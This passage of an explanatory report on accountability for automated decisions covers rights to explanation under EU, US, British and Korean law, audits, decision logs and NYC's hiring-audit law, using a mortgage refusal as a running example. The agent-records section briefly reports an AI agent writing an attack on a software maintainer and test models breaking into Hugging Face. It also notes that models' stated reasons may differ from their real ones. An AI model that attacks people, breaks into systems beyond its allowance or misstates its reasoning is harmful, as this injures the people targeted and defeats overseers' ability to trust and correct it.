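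An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and its result in their case. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. It can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The expert therefore asked for the wrong kind of information, at least as an explanation for CK.

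This largely supported the purposive reading that Selbst and Powles had defended, since the judges reasoned that people can't contest a decision they don't understand. But the judges also suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, with Chris Russell in the same year that they denied the right existed.

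A counterfactual about income alone would not reveal the false debt. The judges dealt with wrong data separately, under the general right in Article 15 to see one's own data and check its accuracy. The applicant should therefore ask for the data as well as the logic behind the decision.

Babic and colleagues would let an organisation defend a decision with good reasons that it thought of later. Such reasons might justify the bank's limit, but they would not satisfy Article 15, because the word "actually" in the ruling means the bank must describe what it did. The bank could meet this duty in full without giving any reason for setting the limit at 10%.

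The judgment also changed who decides about trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Review by the authority or court protects people better than letting the company judge its own claim, but it helps only those prepared to pursue a complaint.

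### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human takes part in the decision. *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in any of the Act's listed areas, such as credit, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

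The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR requires an explanation. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, similarly describes the right as overshadowed by the GDPR. The right should matter most when a person really makes the decision with a machine's help. It could, for example, entitle a loan applicant to an explanation even if a loan officer reads the file.

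People can complain about breaches of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it, but the penalty for ignoring Article 86 depends on national law. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends official guidelines that require a deployer that refuses to explain a decision to quickly give its reasons for refusing. It also recommends that explanations contain enough information for people to recognise a breach, such as missing human oversight. Such an explanation would have helped the mortgage applicant, who had no other way to learn that nobody had opened the file.

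The starting date for Article 86 is somewhat unclear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union published an amending regulation that postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until December 2027 for credit scoring. The regulation also gave providers of existing generative AI systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content. It did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so formally that article has applied since 2 August 2026.

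A bank nevertheless has two good arguments that Article 86 doesn't yet require it to explain its decisions. First, the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. Second, under the amended Article 111, operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply have duties under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. If the vendor never redesigned its credit model, applicants might have no right under Article 86 even in 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

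The second argument seems especially strong because it follows from the wording of the Act and covers every credit model now in use. Until December 2027, someone refused credit should rely on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Regulation B, which sets out the details, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A refusal notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or to meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. Federal regulators enforce the rules, and applicants can sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

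Under Regulation B's official commentary, a lender can pick the principal reasons from a score in more than one way. It can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed, and the choice can change the main reason. In the earlier comparison with the average applicant, the main reason was income. But suppose the applicants who only just pass earn €33,000 and owe €11,000 on average, which gives a risk of 9.9%. Income then accounts for only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 of the difference in log-odds, and debt for 0.04 × 3 = 0.12. A lender that gave only the main reason could lawfully cite income by the first method and debt by the second, and only debt would give the applicant a clue to the mistake.

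The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars on how these rules apply to newer models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms and said that a lender could not use the excuse that its model was too opaque to explain. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a consultancy's summary, adds that lenders remained responsible for the notices when another company supplied the model. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

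Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 circular among the documents affected. But the circulars only interpreted the law. The statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons and make no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't identify its reasons is still breaking the law, although it may now worry more about private lawsuits than about the regulator.

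A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a report from a credit agency. The lender must name the agency and tell the applicant how to get the report and dispute its contents.

### Two letters to the same applicant

In the EU, a full answer from the bank could read like this:

> We refused your mortgage application by an automated decision. Our model estimated an 11.5% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications when this risk is above 10%. The model used your income of €32,000, which you stated on your application, and your debts of €14,000, a figure we obtained from [name of the data supplier]. A higher income lowers the estimated risk and higher debts raise it. We would have accepted your application if your income had been the same and your debts had been €10,050 or less. You can give us your view, ask us to correct your data, ask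 for a member of staff to review the decision, and contest it. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The applicant would receive most of this only by asking for it. The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive requires a lender to tell applicants without delay that it has refused them and to disclose any use of automated processing. If the refusal resulted from consulting a credit database, the lender must also name the database and disclose what it found there. The applicant might therefore learn about the €14,000 without writing to the bank, but only if the supplier's records count as such a database.

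If an American bank refused the same person, its letter could be much less specific:

> We refused your mortgage application. The principal reasons were excessive obligations in relation to income, and insufficient income for the amount of credit requested. We based this decision partly on a report from [name, address and telephone number of the data supplier]. The supplier did not make the decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You can get a free copy of the report if you ask the supplier within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.

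The bank would also include a standard notice about discrimination and, if it had used a credit score as the law defines one, that score. It would not have to disclose the recorded debt, its 10% limit or what would have changed the decision.

The American letter has the considerable advantage of arriving without a request, since many people wouldn't know they could ask. It also sends the applicant directly to the supplier, which normally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. But the applicant has to order the report before seeing the €14,000 figure, and correcting that figure doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider. The European answer shows the applicant the wrong figure and gives them a way to contest the refusal itself.

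### Houston's teachers

The US Constitution can also require a public body to make its decisions open to challenge, even if no statute mentions explanations. The Houston Independent School District scored teachers by their estimated effect on pupils' test results and could dismiss those who scored badly. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district.

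The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected several of its claims but allowed its due process claim to go to trial. The Constitution forbids the state to take away a protected job without due process, meaning a fair procedure, and the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

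The judge wrote that if secret algorithms prevent a fair procedure, the agency should give up the policy and the company can keep its secret. He did not order SAS to publish its method. Under the European approach, by contrast, a court or regulator looks at the secret and decides how much to reveal. The judge's approach is simpler for the person affected, who no longer has to understand the score, but it works only where a court can stop the decision-maker from using the score.

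The district settled before trial in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. Due process binds public bodies, so the ruling would not help someone refused by a private bank.

### Newer laws in California, Colorado, Britain and South Korea

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using it and, on request, explain the technology's logic and how they used its output to reach a decision about that person. The regulator and the state's attorney general enforce the rules.

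A business can't avoid these rules by adding a nominal reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The loan officer would not meet these requirements. But the rules would probably not help the mortgage applicant, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal law on financial privacy covers.

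Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, including how much an AI system had contributed and where the data came from. That version seems never to have taken effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then passed a narrower replacement in May 2026 that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement appears to keep a duty to describe the technology's role in an unfavourable decision, along with ways to correct wrong data and request human review. The attorney general would enforce it.

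Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but loosened them with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so these duties would still apply to a bank whose officer approved decisions without reading them. People can still request information about the logic behind a decision, and the Information Commissioner enforces these rules.

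South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It states that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, must have a plan for giving such explanations. The limit to what is possible could weaken the right considerably, since a company that chose an opaque model might have to explain less than one that chose a readable model. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

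### What people receive when they ask

CK's case shows that a right can achieve little without enforcement. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce it, saying the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She went back to court, and the Vienna judges referred the case to the CJEU in 2022. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had won, and the case still had to return to Vienna for a decision on what the company must do.

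Researchers who have sent requests to companies also report poor results. Jacob Dexe and colleagues recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022) reports shortcomings and omissions in the replies. One possible reason was that the GDPR's language versions describe "meaningful information" differently. The CJEU later noticed the same differences and ruled that all the meanings apply together, so insurers now have less room for a narrow reading. Some of the insurers might also have argued that they owed customers less information because setting a premium wasn't a solely automated decision with significant effects.

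Jacob Kröger and colleagues studied the simpler right to a copy of one's data in *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020). Posing as ordinary users, they sent requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps in several rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the companies could not be reached or never replied, and 15% to 53% of the requests succeeded. The success rate fell after the GDPR began to apply. Banks may have a better record because they have more experience with regulators, but the mortgage applicant depends on this same right to see the recorded debt.

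When a law requires organisations to disclose information without a request, outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are complying. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to notify candidates and publish an audit of the tool for bias. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 391 employers checked by 155 student investigators, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law leaves employers to judge whether their own tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. An employer with no notice might therefore be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover or using no tool at all, and neither job applicants nor the researchers could tell which.

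## Designing systems so that people can answer for them

A right to an explanation achieves little if nobody kept the records needed to give one, or if outsiders can't tell whether an organisation is complying. Designers can prevent some of these problems by deciding early what a system must do, who answers for each choice, and what evidence the system will produce.

### From a value to a test

Dignum's September 2017 article adds three tasks to the analysis phase of ordinary software engineering. Designers identify the values the system should respect. They choose how it will settle moral questions, for instance by algorithm, by leaving the choice to users, or through regulation. Then they link these values to formal requirements.

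*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Dignum and colleagues, 2019) links values to requirements for a mortgage system through statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a bank might decide that using only personal information the tax agency already holds counts as respecting customers' privacy. The requirement is then that nobody enters any other kind of data. A monitor can check this from the system's inputs and outputs alone, so the method also suits models whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

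Fairness takes more work because it has several meanings here. Aler Tubella and colleagues want a mortgage system to be fair between the bank and the customer, between customers, and over time, so that the bank doesn't change its policy without warning. In the mortgage case, "fair treatment" might lead to these requirements.

| Norm | Testable requirement | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar customers get similar scores | Near the limit, €1,000 more debt raises the estimated risk by at most 0.5 percentage points | The vendor's head of modelling |
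| The bank counts only a person's own debts | No refusal goes out until the applicant has seen the listed debts and had a chance to dispute them | The bank's head of lending |
| Customers get warning of a stricter policy | The bank announces a lower limit 30 days before applying it | The bank's chief risk officer |

The two-input model passes the test for similar scores, since an extra €1,000 of debt near the limit adds about 0.4 points. The refused applicant's case also passes, because the model treated them like anyone else with recorded debts of €14,000. Only the requirement about disputed debts would have exposed the mistake, and someone would have had to think of that requirement beforehand. Dignum's method requires designers to state how they interpret a value, but they can still choose a poor interpretation.

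The bank must also decide who or what deliberates. It could let the model handle clear cases and give officers every application with an estimated risk between 8% and 12%, including this one.

Some norms are easier to build into a system than to monitor. As Aler Tubella and colleagues point out, a bank could train a neural network on its past decisions to keep new ones consistent with them. But checking that no decision differs too much from those in similar cases requires data on many applicants. Overly crude requirements may also block acceptable decisions, and very specific ones may prevent the system from adapting.

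If each requirement has a name beside it, people know whom to ask, but the named person also needs the authority to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when someone is responsible on paper but can't intervene. Porter and colleagues warn that punishing people just for holding a role makes them scapegoats. The head of lending should therefore be able to hold back refusals, and should answer mainly for the choice of requirement and how well the bank enforces it.

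A careful design can also inspire too much confidence. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which proposes adding a layer of explicit probabilistic reasoning to language models, warns that the layer's orderly, auditable records may carry more authority than a model's output alone. Mistakes by the people who specify the layer could then do more harm, although others could also find and correct them more easily. Similarly, a loan officer might be less likely to question a refusal that had passed three fairness tests.

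### Documents and internal audits

Developers also need to record what they built and why. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe who collected a dataset, how they collected it, and which uses it suits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended use and its test results for different groups of people.

In the mortgage case, a datasheet could state that the supplier sometimes matches debts to people by name alone, and a model card could state that the model treats every recorded debt as correct, but someone has to be assigned to read both.

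Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose a five-stage procedure in which a company's internal auditors examine a system before launch. They borrow from older industries such as medical devices, where American law requires manufacturers to document their design process so that others can audit it.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they might do at the bank |
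|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose, its values and whom it could harm | Ask what a wrongful refusal costs an applicant |
| Mapping | Record who did what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Learn that nobody checks how the supplier matches debts |
| Artifact collection | Gather documents such as datasheets and model cards | Find that the supplier gives no error rate |
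| Testing | Look for ways the system fails | Put false debts into test files and count how many get through |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the values from scoping and plan changes | Advise against launch until applicants can dispute their debts |

Scoping can reveal problems even in a trivial product. Raji and colleagues invent a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It would work badly for some people with autism, and for people from cultures where formal photographs call for a serious face. Another of their examples, a tool that screens for child abuse, could separate families through false alarms or leave a child in mortal danger by missing a case. Because developers may not notice their own assumptions, Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the review.

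The auditors rank the possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A false debt might get 8 × 3 × 9 = 216, and a computer outage 4 × 5 × 1 = 20. Outages happen more often, but everyone notices them. The scores are rough guesses, but here they would point the auditors to a failure that nobody would otherwise see.

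Internal auditors can usually see records and question staff in ways that outsiders can't. But they work for the company, and if managers overrule them, the public may never find out. An internal audit helps a bank prepare an account of its conduct, but it doesn't give the applicant a forum. Because the audit takes place before launch, auditors can find a weak check on debts but not this particular false debt.

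Some evidence on whether ethical procedures change what developers do comes from *Ethically Aligned Design* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), a study of five teams of Finnish students who had to follow a nine-step method for ethical decisions while designing a futuristic product. The method produced a record of decisions and reasons and made the students think more about their responsibility, though they disliked using it. But the teams were unsure who could be held accountable for their designs, and some passed accountability on to the end user. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that the method "does not deliver accountability" and that its effect would end once the outside pressure stopped. Five student projects can't show how companies behave, and because all the projects belonged to one course, the claim about lasting effects is closer to a prediction than a finding.

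### Logs that let someone reconstruct a decision

Explaining one refusal requires a log, which automatically records what happened in that case. A good log of the mortgage refusal might contain these entries.

| Entry | In the mortgage case |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version in use that day |
| Income and its source | €32,000, from the application form |
| Each debt and its source | €4,000 and €10,000, both from the supplier |
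| How the supplier matched each debt | €4,000 by name, birth date and address; €10,000 by name alone |
| Debts the applicant declared | €4,000, if the form asked for them |
| Score and limit | 11.5% and 10% |
| Approval | The officer's name, the time, and the fact that the file stayed closed |

An investigator could run the same version of the model on the same figures and get 11.5% again. But this wouldn't show that the figures were true, and it would work even if the log gave only the total debt of €14,000. The investigator would find the mistake from the entries showing the separate €10,000 debt, the weak match, and the difference between the recorded and declared debts. The approval entry would show that the officer didn't check. The bank also needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep old versions of the model available, since a vendor that hosts its own model can replace it at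 any time.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists minimum entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These entries include the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Credit scoring has no such list, so a vendor might comply without recording where each debt came from. These rules were postponed until December 2027 for credit scoring.

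Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, while banks keep them with the records that financial services law requires. Disputes can last much longer than six months. CK, the Austrian customer who asked why a phone company had refused her, was still in court more than five years after first winning her case. Draft rules in Illinois would make employers keep records of their AI use for four years, but as of June 2026 the state had postponed its hearing on them, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

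In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed equipping robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it caused an accident. Similar data allowed the NTSB, in its investigation of the Tempe crash, to establish when Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg and how it classified her. Flight recorders improve safety partly because independent investigators read them and publish their findings, which a recorder alone can't guarantee.

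### Records of what agents do

Cranefield and Oren note that a software agent that may have to account for its actions must decide what information to preserve. It also needs to record who gave it the task. Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent to book a flight, and the booking agent passes the payment to a second agent. A delegation record would state who handed over the task, who received it, what the recipient was allowed to do, and until when. If the traveller had allowed €400 and the payment agent spent €900, the records would show whether the booking agent had raised the limit or the payment agent had ignored it.

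In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed building such records on existing internet standards that let people give an app limited access to their accounts. Digital signatures would let people detect later changes to a record.

The OpenClaw agent that wrote an attack on a software maintainer had no such link to a person, though it had a blog and accounts on several sites. Nguyen and colleagues report that its operator could not be identified for over a week, and that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. A registered identifier could have shortened the search, but it would not have explained the attack.

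Even a complete log may not make the cause of a failure obvious. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People marked which agent had made the decisive mistake and at which step. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%, though newer models would probably do better. Logs should also record what each agent did, such as its searches, messages and payments, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

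Somebody also has to act on what the records show. OpenAI's staff noticed the suspicious activity in June 2026, weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, but advised that the test could continue.

### Contesting and correcting a decision

A log helps the refused applicant only if a complaint leads someone to open it. The refusal letter should therefore list the figures the bank used and name a contact. A reviewer other than the original officer should have a deadline, access to the log and the power to reverse the refusal. The reviewer could then see the disputed €10,000, ask the supplier about it, and run the model again with €4,000 instead.

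When the supplier corrects the false debt in its own file, the GDPR normally requires it to also tell the companies to which it disclosed the debt. After one such complaint, the bank can also search its logs for other refusals that depended on a debt matched by name alone, which could help people who never knew they had grounds to complain.

The No Robo Bosses Act, a California law due to take effect in July 2027, requires part of such a route for employees. It covers dismissals and disciplinary decisions, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. An employer that relies mainly on an automated system for such a decision must give the employee a human contact for questions and explain the right of access and how to use it. The law also requires a human to take part in these decisions. At the bank, the applicant would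 still have no mortgage if the contact could answer questions but not change the decision.

Serious or repeated failures call for an investigator who is independent of both the bank and the vendor. The investigator could apply Porter and colleagues' distinction between cause and blame by looking for causes and leaving a separate forum to judge blame later. The loan officer might then admit more readily that there was no time to confirm debts, and the investigator could recommend a change to the whole process, such as giving officers more time for each file.

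### New York City's experience

New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence on mandatory audits. Since July 2023, it has required an independent bias audit of hiring tools every year. Student investigators found that only about 5% of the employers they checked had published one.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Another possibility is that the employer found a bad result and kept it private. A single violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore be safer breaking this law than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

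Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer see the earlier results there.

The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex and none advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing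 data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

The law doesn't require employers to reach 0.8 or any other ratio. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

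Wright and colleagues had noted that the law relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but that can't explain why the department missed so much in material it had already reviewed. The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October 2026 the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. Its $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash that September was about delivery workers' pay, so it doesn't show that the department enforces the hiring law better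 than before.

New York's experience is better evidence against this law's design than against audits in general. Employers decided whether the law covered them, nobody collected the reports in one place, and the law itself attached no consequence to a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating a public repository, standardizing formats and preserving old audits. These changes would make the results easier to find and compare, but a regulator would still need to know which employers use such tools. Self-reporting also weakens the city's oversight of its own agencies' AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

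### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of checking

A log detailed enough to expose a false debt also contains an applicant's finances and a minute-by-minute record of an officer's work. An AI agent's log may include messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Organisations can reduce the risk to privacy by limiting who may open a log, recording each time someone does, and deleting it once the deadline for complaints and lawsuits has passed. Privacy and accountability still conflict, because giving people longer to complain means keeping personal data for longer.

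Companies also object that records could reveal trade secrets. One computer scientist interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues said that even a company's purpose in using AI could almost count as a trade secret. But the entries that would expose the false debt contain nothing about the model's weights, and the bank could record them without the vendor's help. Secrecy is a greater obstacle to auditing the model itself. Wright and colleagues note that New York employers and their auditors typically had no direct access to a vendor's training data or the inner workings of its tool. A regulator or court could inspect these in confidence.

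Checking also costs money. If confirming one applicant's debts takes 15 minutes of an officer's time at €40 an hour, each check costs €10. If one refusal in 500 rests on a false debt, preventing a wrongful refusal costs €5,000, well below the €20,000 in compensation assumed earlier. At one in 5,000, it costs €50,000, and a bank that considered only its own money would not check. The bank would first have to check a sample of files to estimate its error rate.

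Paperwork that changes nothing wastes effort. An organisation can avoid this by tying each document to a decision that somebody could make differently. For example, a record in the datasheet that debts were matched by name alone could automatically block the launch until the head of lending had approved a way to check the matches.
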